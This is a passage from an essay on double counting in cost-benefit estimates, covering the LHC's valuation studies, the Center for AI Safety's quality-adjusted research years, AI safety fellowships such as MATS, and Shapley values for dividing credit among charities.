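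Up to 2013, those 12 centres account for €420 million of the savings, and the 38 contributors for €17.5 million. The team in effect assumed that the contributors would have shared the cost of replacing CERN's half and that each of the other 12 would have worked alone. If the 12 had also shared the cost of a single program, the €420 million would fall to €35 million. The total savings of €2.8 billion would then fall to about €0.3 billion, if they split in the same proportions, and the collider's surplus to about €0.4 billion. Some centres might have done without such a program, in which case its value to them is what they would have been willing to pay for it.

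ROOT has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Florio and colleagues note that the saving per user ranges from nothing, for people who would otherwise use the free program R, to €17,000 a year for the most expensive alternative. Their figure of €1,500 is between the two, but the benefit from ROOT is very small if most of its users would have switched to R. ROOT also dates from 1997 and GEANT4 from 1999, about a decade before the collider ran. CERN might have written similar software without the LHC, because its other experiments needed software too.

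The public value line adds up 30 years of payments at face value, on the grounds that the value arises at a single moment. Discounting the payments by 3% a year, as the other lines do, would reduce the total from 3.2 to about 2.1 billion. However, the highest amount the survey offered was €2 a year, and 43% of the students chose it, so some would probably have paid more.

The 9.3% salary gain comes from people's own judgement of what the LHC did for them. Florio and colleagues wanted to compare former students with similar people who never worked there, but too few had yet entered the job market. Students who win a place at CERN might have earned more than their peers anyway. Current students' average estimate was very close to that of former students, which the team took as a sign that both groups were well informed, though both may also have heard the same things about careers after CERN.

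### The upgrade

CERN is now upgrading the collider to produce several times as many collisions, a project called the High-Luminosity LHC. Bastianin and colleagues estimated the upgrade's value up to 2038 by calculating every cost and benefit with and without it, then subtracting. They point out that the 2016 study did not detail what would have happened otherwise. They assume that without the upgrade, experiments would continue until 2031 and CERN's staff would then move to other work.

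| Line, in millions of Swiss francs | With upgrade | Without upgrade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,379 | 6,302 | 2,077 |
| Software | 6,029 | 5,591 | 438 |
| Suppliers' profits | 4,158 | 2,653 | 1,505 |
| Public value of knowledge | 3,110 | 2,557 | 553 |
| Cultural effects | 3,319 | 3,028 | 291 |
| Publications | 613 | 322 | 290 |
| Total benefit | 25,608 | 20,453 | 5,155 |
| Cost | 22,292 | 19,356 | 2,936 |
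| Net value | 3,316 | 1,097 | 2,219 |

Each franc spent on the upgrade returns about 1.76 francs in benefits. The software is worth 6,029 million francs in the upgraded collider's accounts, but 93% of that value would exist without the upgrade, so failing to subtract it would overstate the upgrade's benefits.

Two features of the new estimate weaken the case for the original surplus. The estimate without the upgrade covers nearly the same machine as the 2016 study, yet its surplus is only 1.1 billion francs on a cost of 19.4 billion. The two studies use different periods and base years, so they aren't directly comparable, but a surplus of about 6% is much smaller than the 21% that Florio and colleagues found. The trainee numbers are also hard to reconcile. The 2022 study's forecast is 20,770 young researchers without the upgrade, whereas the 2016 study's was about 36,800 by 2025. This discrepancy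 matters because training accounts for 40% of the upgrade's added benefit.

The estimate has changed with each version. CERN Courier's *LHC upgrade brings benefits beyond physics* (2018) gave a ratio of 1.8 and an added cost of about 2.9 billion francs. Bastianin (2021), in *Findings from the LHC/HL-LHC Programme*, gave a ratio of 1.7 and a 13% chance of a negative result. The 2022 study puts that chance at 6.3%, but this figure covers the upgraded collider as a whole, including everything spent since 1993, because the researchers simulated only that scenario. A funder therefore can't use it to judge how likely the upgrade alone is to lose money.

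The simulation also counts software that CERN has yet to write for the upgrade. The researchers estimated its value by multiplying the value of ROOT by a random factor that is most likely to be 2 but can reach 45. The factor averages 16, so including this software probably lowers the chance of a negative result considerably.

### Criticism of the method

Herwig Schopper, a former director general of CERN, commented on drafts of the 2016 study and then published a response, *Some remarks concerning the cost/benefit analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (Schopper, 2016). He accepts that the net value is positive but considers it very uncertain. He argues that the collider's main product is new knowledge, whose value to society is hard to express in money. CERN's founders also gave it the task of bringing nations together, and nobody has found a way to measure its success at that in economic terms.

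His other objection is that the LHC is so closely tied to the rest of CERN that its costs and benefits are difficult to separate. Florio and colleagues handled this by attributing to the collider 30% of the students who came to CERN in the mid-1990s, 85% of those who came from 2008, and 80% of visitors throughout. An estimate for CERN's other programmes could count only the remaining students and visitors. Otherwise some benefits would be counted twice, and the two estimates together would exceed the value of the laboratory. Florio and colleagues describe no such share for ROOT or GEANT4 and seem to credit the LHC with the software's whole value to outsiders, so an estimate for any other CERN programme would have to leave that value out.

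An Italian re-examination, *La Cost-Benefit Analysis delle grandi infrastrutture*, aims to add the risk of accidents at the collider to the 2016 estimate. Florio and colleagues had left out major accidents and the cost of dismantling the machine, both of which would reduce the surplus, because they could not reliably forecast either.

Schopper thinks partial results, such as those for education or technology transfer, can be more useful than the total. CERN could use the training estimate to decide how much to spend on helping students find jobs, and overlaps with the other estimates would not affect that decision. But a funder who wants to know whether the collider was worth €13.5 billion still has to add the estimates together.

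## Researchers trained by fellowships and by research agendas

Training was the largest benefit in the estimate for the Large Hadron Collider, where the Milan team valued it by the extra salary that former students earn. Funders of AI safety research care more about the research a trained person later does. That benefit is easier to count twice, because the estimate for a research agenda already includes the work of the people it employs.

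Suppose the invented agenda's $2 million fellowship trains ten people, and one of them spends three years on the agenda before moving to other work. Her three years contribute to the 0.05 chance of success, and her later work makes up a tenth of the 6 that the agenda's estimate gives for trained people. The fellowship's organisers attribute her whole career to the $200,000 they spent on her. A funder who adds the two estimates counts her whole career twice.

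The careless total of 52 included only part of this error, the 6 for later work that appears in both budgets. The three years on the agenda are easier to miss because the estimate has no line for labour.

### The quality-adjusted research year

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published cost-effectiveness models it had commissioned to help it choose between field-building programmes. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done today by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The research topic must be as useful to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop AI models from failing on inputs designed to fool them.

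The modellers convert other work into this unit with weights. Each weight is a rate of exchange, the number of standard hours that someone would give up for one hour of the work in question. A scientist's weight is 1, a professor's is 10, and an engineer's or a PhD student's is 0.1. Ability and relevance (the usefulness of the topic) have weights of their own. The formula for one person is:

QARYs = researcher type × ability × the total over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

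The benefit of a programme is the QARYs its participants produce with it minus those they would produce without it. The modellers' simplest student example has a budget of $200,000 and ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Any who do would start work in two years and continue until year 60. With the programme they study adversarial robustness, and without it they study something with no relevance to safety. Each student is expected to produce 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the programme and none without it, so the programme gains 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars. The programme produces no additional scientists, so the whole gain comes from the change of topic.

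The example leaves out the time discount, which reduces the value of research by 20% for each year of delay. The discount alone reduces the 11.6 QARYs to about 0.6. In the full models, one year of research today is worth more than five years of it eight years from now. The modellers reason that new research fields often grow exponentially at first, so early work has more influence on their direction. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. They acknowledge that others would put more value on later research, which can draw on more advanced models and better concepts.

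### Results and the high baseline

The models compare programmes with two hypothetical grants that pay a talented researcher directly to work on trojans. Trojans are hidden behaviours that someone plants in an AI model and that a trigger later sets off.

| Programme | Cost in dollars | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
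| Undergraduate research stipends | 50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference | 110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Baseline: one scientist for one year | 500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | 250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The Center for AI Safety calls the results a starting point for discussion. The inputs came from its own staff and from surveys of people who run such programmes, and the modellers didn't discuss the figures for the Atlas Fellowship with its main organisers.

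One reader asked how one year of funding could produce about 84 years of research. A modeller replied that the baseline scientist is ten times as able as the average and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, for a combined factor of 100. Discounting within the year and productivity slightly below its peak reduce this to 84. The PhD student has the same two advantages but a weight of 0.1, about half the productivity and five years of discounting. Another reader found that every ability setting in the published code was one, and asked where the factor of ten came from.

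The answer explains the arithmetic, but it also shows how the same research could be counted twice. A scientist ten times as able as her peers probably owes some of her ability to earlier training. If she once held an undergraduate stipend, the stipend programme's estimate may already include the year of research counted as 84 QARYs under the salary grant.

The costs in the table also cover different things. The baseline's $500,000 pays for research, whereas the $50,000 for stipends pays for a small part of the students' preparation, and later employers pay for their research. A scientist of average ability would produce about 8.4 QARYs a year on the baseline's terms, so 17 QARYs represent at least two years of her work, or $1 million. Including that pay lowers the stipends' yield from 340 QARYs per million dollars to about 16. The true cost is probably higher, because most of the students'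 research is years away and the discount means that they need more working years to produce 17 QARYs. But some of them would have drawn a salary for other research anyway, in which case the world loses only the value of that other research.

The models avoid one kind of double counting. Some people who submit research to a workshop also attend it, so the modellers count as attendees only those who submitted nothing. They make no such adjustment between programmes, and say they ignore interactions between them. Yet in a manual count of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, 139 had done at least one other fellowship. The separate alumni counts for the nine programmes add up to 665, so a simple sum seems to include some people twice.

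### Adding research years to an agenda

The Center for AI Safety chose QARYs over final outcomes, such as a reduction in the risk of human extinction, because converting research into outcomes requires strong assumptions. It is easier to check how many researchers a programme reaches and what they work on. A QARY therefore measures the labour that goes into research, while an agenda's expected value measures what that labour achieves.

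To add the two together, a funder needs a price for a QARY. The Center suggests something similar, a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, to keep priorities consistent. Suppose the funder of the invented agenda sets the price at $0.5 million, and each year a fellow spends on the agenda counts as one QARY. Ten fellows working for three years produce 30 QARYs, worth $15 million. Their later work adds the $6 million for trained people. The funder adds this $21 million for the fellowship to the agenda's $34.25 million and gets $55.25 million. The whole $21 million is excess, because the $15 million is the value of the labour behind the agenda's success and byproducts, and the $6 million is already in the agenda's estimate.

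The problem with the 15 can be seen by supposing that the agenda's goal is worthless. The success line would fall from 20 to zero, but the fellowship's 15 would not change, because the price per QARY doesn't depend on what the research was for.

The relevance weight does take account of this, but in a way that makes the overlap worse. Relevance is the modellers' judgement of how much a topic matters to safety, so a funder who rates a topic highly because its agenda might succeed has already counted part of the value of success in the QARY. The Center found that the choice between two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's estimated benefit more than a thousandfold.

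The time discount raises a similar problem. One reason to value early research more is that it shapes the field and draws in other people. A funder who uses the 20% discount and then adds a separate line for field growth may count some of that growth twice. The people it drew in may appear a third time, in the estimates for the programmes that trained them.

A funder can still use both measures, with QARYs helping to choose between two fellowships and an expected value helping to decide whether to fund the agenda. A funder that must put both into one sum should leave out the years that fellows spend on the agenda and replace the 6 with the value of their later work.

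### Dafoe's 80%

On some views, most of the value of research comes from the people it develops. Dafoe (2020) makes this case in *AI Governance* for research on the decisions and institutions that could help humanity manage advanced AI. He contrasts a product model of research funding with a field-building model. On the product model, a grant is valuable for the answer it produces, as with money for a COVID-19 vaccine. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from increasing the number of people who work on a subject and improving their insight, connections and authority.

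Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the research product. He lists expertise from other disciplines, greater competence among the researchers, prestige for people with thoughtful views, a larger network, and the training and placing of junior researchers. In a footnote to the version from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, he puts the research product's share higher for AI safety research, but still below 50%.

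These figures are personal judgements, which he supports with an argument about planning. He thinks any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, but that the people who write it would learn things they could use later. His example is the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, which depended on espionage, bargaining between governments and the personalities of a few officials. He argues that it would have helped to have a range of experts who could adapt to events and whom the people in power trusted.

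If he is right, the invented agenda's estimate of 6 for people is far too low. The rest of its benefit is 34.25 − 6 = 28.25, so people and the field would have to be worth 113 to make up 80% of the total, or more than 28.25 to make up more than half, as he believes they do in AI safety. An estimator who accepts either figure can use it in place of the 6, but not in addition to it.

An estimator should not multiply a project's value to allow for the people it trains if other lines of the estimate already include part of what those people achieve. In Dafoe's account, research produces assets such as knowledge and competent advisers, which later help someone make a better decision. Most of the value arises when the decision is made. If a report and the adviser who wrote it both improve the same treaty, their joint value is the improvement in the treaty. An estimator who has valued the report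 by its effect on the treaty would count some of that improvement twice if she multiplied the figure by five to allow for the adviser.

Like Nanda's arguments for interpretability, the assets on this list are hard to separate. Growth of the field, for example, includes better career paths and more room for junior staff, which is hard to distinguish from training and placing junior researchers. Giving each of the five assets its own line in the estimate would probably count some people more than once.

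Dafoe adds that most researchers should concentrate on producing good research, even if its main value is in what they learn. He notes that governments fund basic science in much the same way, choosing projects on their merits but justifying the expense by the expertise it creates. The research and the training therefore often share a single cost, and a funder who credits a grant with both can subtract that cost once. Dafoe also says that the product model becomes more suitable when a problem is urgent and needs a written solution, so his 80% estimate from 2020 may be too high for work on problems that governments now face.

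### What the fellowships claim

The value of training researchers depends on what the training changes, and the programmes' own evidence on this is weak. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, reports 446 fellows over four years. About 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded organisations. These figures show where alumni ended up, but some would have got there without the fellowship.

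Alumni surveys give more direct evidence of what would have happened without a fellowship. In an earlier survey by MATS, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines two very different degrees of confidence. Some alumni reported only a gain in time. Jesse Hoogland said that the agenda of his organisation, Timaeus, would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. An estimator should credit MATS with that time, much as Open Philanthropy credits its research grants with making results arrive earlier.

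In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, the most commonly named benefits of the fellowship were greater research skill (32 alumni) and a stronger résumé (30), while 21 named a reference from their mentor. Greater skill lets a researcher do more, but a reference may mainly help her get a job that someone equally good would have taken. An unsigned analysis of the survey treats the results as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond.

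Claims about whole organisations are the hardest to add up. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, includes an account by Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research to test AI models for deception. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed its agenda and found its first staff. He also credits a personal grant, which removed his worries about leaving a stable career, and the philanthropic funders who provided Apollo's starting capital.

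Suppose that Apollo is worth 30 and that it needed all three funders. Each funder can truthfully report the whole 30, as with the invented agenda and its fellowship, but the three reports add up to 90. How the funders should share the credit is a separate dispute, which charities that raise money for other charities also face.

In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Of these, 25% listed university groups, 20% listed the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and 12% listed a series of effective altruism conferences. Since one person could name all three, a funder that credits each with every career it influenced could count the same career three times. Coefficient Giving also recruited respondents partly through organisations that do this kind of work, and its staff acknowledge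 that people may have mentioned its grantees because they knew who was asking.

The same case for field-building uses what its supporters call the multiplier argument. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to work on AI safety can almost double her lifetime impact, because she adds her friend's career to her own. This may be a good reason for her to recruit, but the friend will also count her own career, so together they count three careers for two people.

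In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. The evaluator pointed out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to enter the field. Surveys of alumni can't establish whether their employers would otherwise have hired someone as good.

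Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that the program aims to help people enter the field sooner, and that getting people hired who otherwise would not have been is only part of that aim. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. So some of the evidence is unpublished, though it is not independent because Coefficient Giving funds MATS.

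The evaluator proposed comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. Programmes already have the application scores, and anyone can look up most applicants' later jobs. Critics objected that a few exceptional fellows may produce most of the benefit, and that a comparison of borderline applicants would miss them. The evaluator answered that exceptional applicants are the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. Who is right affects how much a fellowship is worth, and nobody has published data that would settle the question.

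Double counting can occur even when each effect is measured perfectly. If a researcher's career depended on both a fellowship and a first job on an agenda, trials of the two would each include her whole career in the measured effect, so a funder who added the results would count it twice.

### One line for each person

The solution is to count a trained person's value on one line only and subtract everything spent on training them. That total is easy to underestimate. MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, but it also pays for housing, meals and a research manager. Its mentors volunteer, so its budget leaves out their time, which they could have spent on their own research.

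Consultants hired by AI Safety Camp, another training programme, estimated that the camp costs roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each additional researcher, and that funding a researcher's work then costs about $80,000 a year. They argued that if a government or a company pays for that work, the camp's funder gets it "for free". The funder does spend nothing on it, but an estimate of the total benefit must still subtract the researcher's pay, or whatever else the money would have achieved, unless the value given for the work is already net of that cost.

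A funder reviewing past grants should include the money spent on training a researcher. A funder deciding whether to employ a researcher who is already trained should leave that cost out, because it can't be recovered. But the baseline must then include everything she would do with that training in another job, and the funder should credit the new grant only with the value beyond that baseline.

Suppose the invented agenda's ten researchers had also needed student stipends totalling 0.5 and mentors who gave up research worth 1.5. Subtracting both amounts lowers the agenda's net value from 22.25 to 20.25. An estimator who instead added the 6 that the stipend programme claims for the same researchers, and subtracted only the 0.5 in stipends, would count the researchers twice and get a net value of 27.75.

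## Charities that claimed the same donations

The argument about shared credit is most developed among charities that raise money for other charities, because donations are easier to trace than careers. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good per dollar. Some ask people to pledge part of their income, some research which charities deserve the money, and some introduce newcomers to the movement. Each estimates how much it has added to people's giving, and several of them can count the same donor.

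*Triple counting impact in EA* (Savoie, 2018) describes a donor who hears about effective altruism from Charity Science, Joey Savoie's own organisation, signs pledges with Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, and then gives $1,000 through the charity evaluator GiveWell. If each of the four organisations spent $500 on bringing her in, each can report that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

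Savoie compared this with a mistake at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, when separate groups estimated the deaths from different diseases. A staff member added up the figures for malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles in one low-income country and got more than the total number of deaths there. The comparison is limited because statisticians can estimate the total number of deaths and agree to assign each one to a single cause, whereas a donation that needed four organisations has no single cause and crediting it to one would be arbitrary.

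### Anna, Bob and Casey

A reader commenting on Savoie's post illustrated the problem with three people. Anna and Bob have $600 each. Anna is choosing between The Life You Can Save and the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bed nets. Bob is choosing between Giving What We Can and AMF. Casey plans to give nothing, but he will give AMF $1,000 if The Life You Can Save introduces him to effective altruism and Giving What We Can then convinces him. The table shows how many dollars reach AMF, assuming that The Life You Can Save and Giving What We Can each need the $600 donation to do their part.

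| | Bob funds Giving What We Can | Bob gives to AMF |
|---|---|---|
| Anna funds The Life You Can Save | 1,000 | 600 |
| Anna gives to AMF | 600 | 1,200 |

If Anna assumes that Bob will fund Giving What We Can, then her $600 brings in $1,000 for AMF if she gives it to The Life You Can Save, but only $600 if she gives it to AMF directly. She therefore funds The Life You Can Save, and Bob reasons the same way about her. Together they spend $1,200 to move $1,000, so AMF receives $200 less than if they had both given to it directly.

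Neither Anna nor Bob can correct this alone. If Anna switches to AMF while Bob doesn't, Casey gives nothing and the total falls to $600. Each is making the best choice given what the other does, so they can reach $1,200 only by deciding together. *The value of coordination* (2016), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls Anna's method the "single player approach" because it holds everyone else constant. It says the approach worked well when effective altruism was small but starts to break down in a community of thousands.

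### Why each claim can be true

Another reader objected that Savoie had found no mistake in the organisations' own figures. As with the invented agenda and its fellowship, each necessary contributor can truthfully claim the whole result, and the only mistake is adding the claims together. The reader's example was Darren, who gives $1 million to effective charities over his lifetime, would have given nothing without Giving What We Can, and is the only donor it ever persuades. Removing either Darren or the organisation loses the $1 million. But each comparison removes only one of them, so the sum of $2 million isn't the difference between any two worlds. Their joint effect is what is lost by removing both at once, which is also $1 million.

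A participant whose team had assessed campaigns for new policies rejected the idea of credit altogether. The team had asked campaigners what share of the credit they deserved and got answers such as 40%, which it couldn't interpret. It learned more by asking when the policy would have changed without the campaign. The participant also pointed out that if 100 groups campaign for a policy and any 50 would have been enough, dividing the credit equally gives each group 1%, even though losing any one group would have changed nothing.

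This reply does not resolve Savoie's practical worry, as its author later agreed. A donor who supports all four organisations based on their separate reports will still spend $2,000 to raise $1,000.

### Sempere's proposal

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, proposed that people should stop maximising their counterfactual value and maximise their Shapley value instead. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of groups that gain by working together. To calculate it, list every order in which the contributors could have joined, note how much each one adds to the total on joining, and average those amounts. The result is the only way of dividing a total that meets four conditions:

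- The shares add up to the total.
- Contributors who make the same difference get the same share.
- Someone who never adds anything gets nothing.
- A contributor's share in two separate projects is the sum of the shares in each.

Sempere illustrated the advantage of Shapley values with a case from Rohin Shah. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and is worth 15, while Q and R cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 each. P needs both donors, so each has a counterfactual value of 15 for funding it, compared with 10 for funding Q or R alone. If both maximise counterfactual value, they fund P, for a total value of 15. Each donor's Shapley value in P is only 7.5, so if both maximise Shapley value, they fund Q and R, for a total value of 20.

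Separate counterfactual values can also add up to less than the total value. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so removing either would have changed almost nothing. Each therefore has a counterfactual value of about zero, but a Shapley value of half the total. Similarly, if a funder supports two interchangeable fellowships, each looks worthless while the other exists, but a funder who cancelled both for that reason would lose everything they produce.

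Hiring is a milder version of the same problem. If an organisation creates a job worth 100 and three equally good applicants have nothing else to do, the organisation gets credit for 75 and each applicant for 8.33. For seven applicants, Sempere gives 85.71 and 2.38, but these add up to 102.4, more than the job is worth. They are the values for six applicants, and the correct values for seven are 87.5 and 1.79.

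### Objections to the Shapley value

The most damaging objection concerns people who have already acted. Suppose Bob has paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can now complete P and add 15, or fund Q and add 10. Her Shapley value in P is still 7.5, so on a simple reading she should fund Q, which leaves the world 5 worse off. A reader raised this objection, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit's criticism of the view that people should judge an action by their share of a collective result.

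In a related case, a donor has $5,000 and two options. The first would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9% certain to fund it anyway, and extra money would achieve nothing. The second would save one life and has no other donor. A crude Shapley calculation divides the three lives equally between two interchangeable donors, so it credits each with 1.5 lives and favors the first option. But choosing that option would add only about 0.003 lives in expectation, because there is just a 0.1% chance that the other donor won't fund it.

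Defenders of the Shapley value reply that these are misuses of it. A decision that someone has already made, or will certainly make, is part of the circumstances, like the price of bed nets. If Alice treats Bob's payment that way, she is the only contributor left, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual value. This answer works, but it means the Shapley value adds nothing when the other party's decision is fixed. Some defenders doubt that such decisions are often fixed. Large funders deal with one another year after year and adjust their budgets to each other's, so it is a mistake for one to treat another's budget as settled.

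The shares also depend on how the estimator counts the contributors. In one of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders raises this to 35%. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each, even though the reminders are the same. The charity remains the better value in both versions, but the choice of how to count could easily reverse the ranking of two charities whose partners are organised differently.

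The estimator must also decide whom to include in the calculation. A critic of the proposal gave the example of a superhero who catches a bus after its driver drives off a cliff. A naive calculation gives the driver half the credit for the rescue. Sempere accepted that an estimator should sometimes leave people out, perhaps those whose aims differ too much from the estimator's.

Finally, the method needs the value of every combination of contributors. Two contributors have four combinations, including the one with neither, and ten have 1,024. Sempere suggests approximations for large groups. The harder problem is that nobody has observed most of those combinations.

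*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value where people cooperate. One reader replied that it helps people choose what to fund only indirectly, through judgements about track records. In *Shapley values II*, Sempere (2020) himself outlined an impossibility theorem for assigning value, similar to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. If such a theorem holds, people will have to choose a measure to suit each decision.

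### Researchers who needed both budgets

The invented agenda and its fellowship together produce researchers worth 6. Under the assumptions so far, neither budget would produce any of that value without the other. Suppose instead that the agenda alone would produce researchers worth 2, because some people would learn on the job, and the fellowship alone would produce researchers worth 1.

Removing the agenda loses 6 − 1 = 5, and removing the fellowship loses 6 − 2 = 4. These counterfactual values add up to 9, which is 3 more than the total of 6. The excess arises because both values include the 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 that exists only when both are funded.

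Each Shapley value is the average of what a budget adds across the two possible orders. If the agenda comes first, it adds 2 and the fellowship then adds 4. If the fellowship comes first, it adds 1 and the agenda then adds 5. The agenda's value is (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 and the fellowship's is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. They add up to 6 because each budget gets half of the 3 that requires both.

| Decision | Figure to use | Agenda | Fellowship |
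|---|---|---|---|
| Fund one budget when the other will go ahead anyway | Counterfactual value | 5 | 4 |
| Fund one budget when the other won't go ahead | Value alone | 2 | 1 |
| Fund both or neither | Joint value | 6 for the two together | 6 for the two together |
| Divide the credit afterwards | Shapley value | 3.5 | 2.5 |

A funder can decide whether to support the fellowship, which costs 2, without calculating a Shapley value. If the funder knows that someone else is paying for the agenda, the fellowship is worth 4 and the funder should support it. If the agenda won't happen, the fellowship is worth only 1 and the funder should refuse. If the agenda has a probability p of going ahead, the fellowship is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, which exceeds 2 when p is above one third.

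Relying on the Shapley value here can cause a loss. Suppose the fellowship cost 3 and the agenda was certain to go ahead, so that the fellowship would add 4. A funder who compared the cost with the fellowship's share of 2.5 would refuse and forgo a net gain of 1. Sempere avoids this by counting what each party could do with its money elsewhere. In his example, AMF's $1 million commitment to bed nets attracts $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have spent it on something half as good. He therefore treats Gates as worth $200,000 alone, and gets shares of $1.1 million for AMF and $300,000 for Gates. If the fellowship's funder could buy benefits of 3 elsewhere with the same money, the fellowship's share becomes (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5, and the funder goes ahead. But this calculation already uses the 4, which the funder could simply have compared with 3.

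The counterfactual values mislead in the opposite situation, when nobody has committed yet. If two funders each had to spend 3.4 on these researchers, each would have a counterfactual value above its cost, 5 for one and 4 for the other. Together they would spend 6.8 to get 6, as Anna and Bob did. They can avoid this by deciding jointly and comparing the total cost of 6.8 with the total value of 6. A single funder who pays for both budgets can do this without negotiating, which is why the original estimate for the invented agenda counted the 6 once.

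Sometimes a grant changes what the other party does, so neither row for a fixed partner applies. A participant in the discussion of Savoie's post imagined that GiveWell spends $6 on research, The Life You Can Save spends $6 on publicising it, and together they raise $10, which neither could raise alone. If GiveWell will do the research regardless, a donor's $6 to The Life You Can Save raises $10. If GiveWell will do the research only if somebody publicises it, the donor's $6 causes GiveWell to spend $6 too. The donor's $6 still gains $10 if GiveWell's money comes from someone who would otherwise have wasted it. If it comes from someone who would have given it to equally good charities, the gain is only $4, because those charities lose $6.

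The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit afterwards because the shares can't add up to more than the total. A funder might use it to judge track records, or two funders might use it to write reports that a third person can add together without double counting. The shares still depend on how many contributors are counted. If the agenda's money came as two grants, one for salaries and one for computing, and neither was any use without the other, the fellowship's share would fall from 2.5 to 2. The funders should agree on the list of contributors before anyone calculates the shares.

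### Whether undercounting cancels the error

Someone from 80,000 Hours argued in a comment on Savoie's post that double counting is rarely serious in practice. The charity seldom claims more than 30% of the value of a career change, and it usually assumes that it brought the change forward by six months to four years. At 30% each, four organisations would have to claim the same result before the total exceeded 100%. Organisations can also claim too little. One that does something another group would have done anyway may give itself no credit, even though it freed that group to do something else. On this view, the claims probably add up to about the right amount, and other uncertainties matter more.

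*Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) estimated that each dollar the organisation spent caused $6 of giving to highly effective charities. If a donor would have given nothing if either Giving What We Can or GiveWell had not existed, the evaluation counts the full donation. Whitfield's reason is that, given that GiveWell exists, Giving What We Can's incentive to work with that donor should reflect the whole amount. This matches the first row of the table and suits a donor who is deciding about Giving What We Can alone. However, a donor could not add this estimate to one from a GiveWell report that counted the same donations.

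Giving What We Can does split the value within its own pledge work. It estimates that an average pledge to give 10% of one's income brings effective charities an extra $15,000. It advises its partners to claim $10,000 of that for winning a new pledge, and claims the other $5,000 for helping people keep it. Otherwise a partner might spend $14,000 to win a pledge and Giving What We Can another $3,000 to maintain it, a total of $17,000 to raise $15,000 in donations. Whitfield calls the split subjective and says the aim was to set good incentives.

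The evaluation also undercounts in several places. It assumes that Giving What We Can had no influence on pledgers who give more than $1 million a year, and it leaves out an anonymous donor of about $10 million. It also misses some donations because of a change in method. The evaluation averages two ways of valuing pledges, one that counts a pledger's expected lifetime giving when the pledge begins and one that counts donations as they arrive. The previous evaluation weighted these at about a third and two thirds, while the new one weights them equally. For someone who pledged in 2022, about a third of her later donations were counted at the start and half are counted as she makes them, so about a sixth are never counted.

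Uncertainty about the other inputs is large. The multiplier falls from 6 to 0.9 when every assumption is at its most sceptical. The previous evaluation estimated it at 30, though for a period with lower costs and faster growth. *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* gets between 8.3 and 9.2 by changing the model of how pledgers' donations develop over time. *GWWC's giving multiplier* estimates a return of about 13 on an additional dollar in 2025.

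To see how much the overlap matters, a funder can count the full $6 and add to the cost whatever other necessary organisations spend on bringing in the same donors. If they spend $1 for every dollar that Giving What We Can spends, the joint return falls from 6 to 3, which is still good. It would fall to break-even only if they spent $5. At this average return, the sceptics are right that the correction matters less than the other uncertainties.

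Double counting matters much more when the return is close to 1. A reader of the evaluation estimated that an additional dollar to Giving What We Can in 2023 and 2024 raised only $1.06, using an outside estimate that the return on an extra dollar is 17.6% of the average. If that is right, six cents of spending by other organisations would cancel the gain. Giving What We Can disputes the figure because its average includes fixed costs, such as its donation platform, and because it starts new work to win pledges only if it expects at least $5 for each dollar. It hasn't made its own estimate of the return on an extra dollar.

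The undercounts don't reliably cancel the overlap, because the two have different causes. Leaving out millionaires lowers an organisation's figure by an amount that depends on how many millionaires it has, not on what other groups did to persuade its ordinary donors. An organisation with cautious methods and few partners may report too little, while one with bolder methods and many partners reports too much. Even if their sum is about right, a funder comparing the two figures could choose the wrong organisation.

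## Logical induction as a result and as a step to later results

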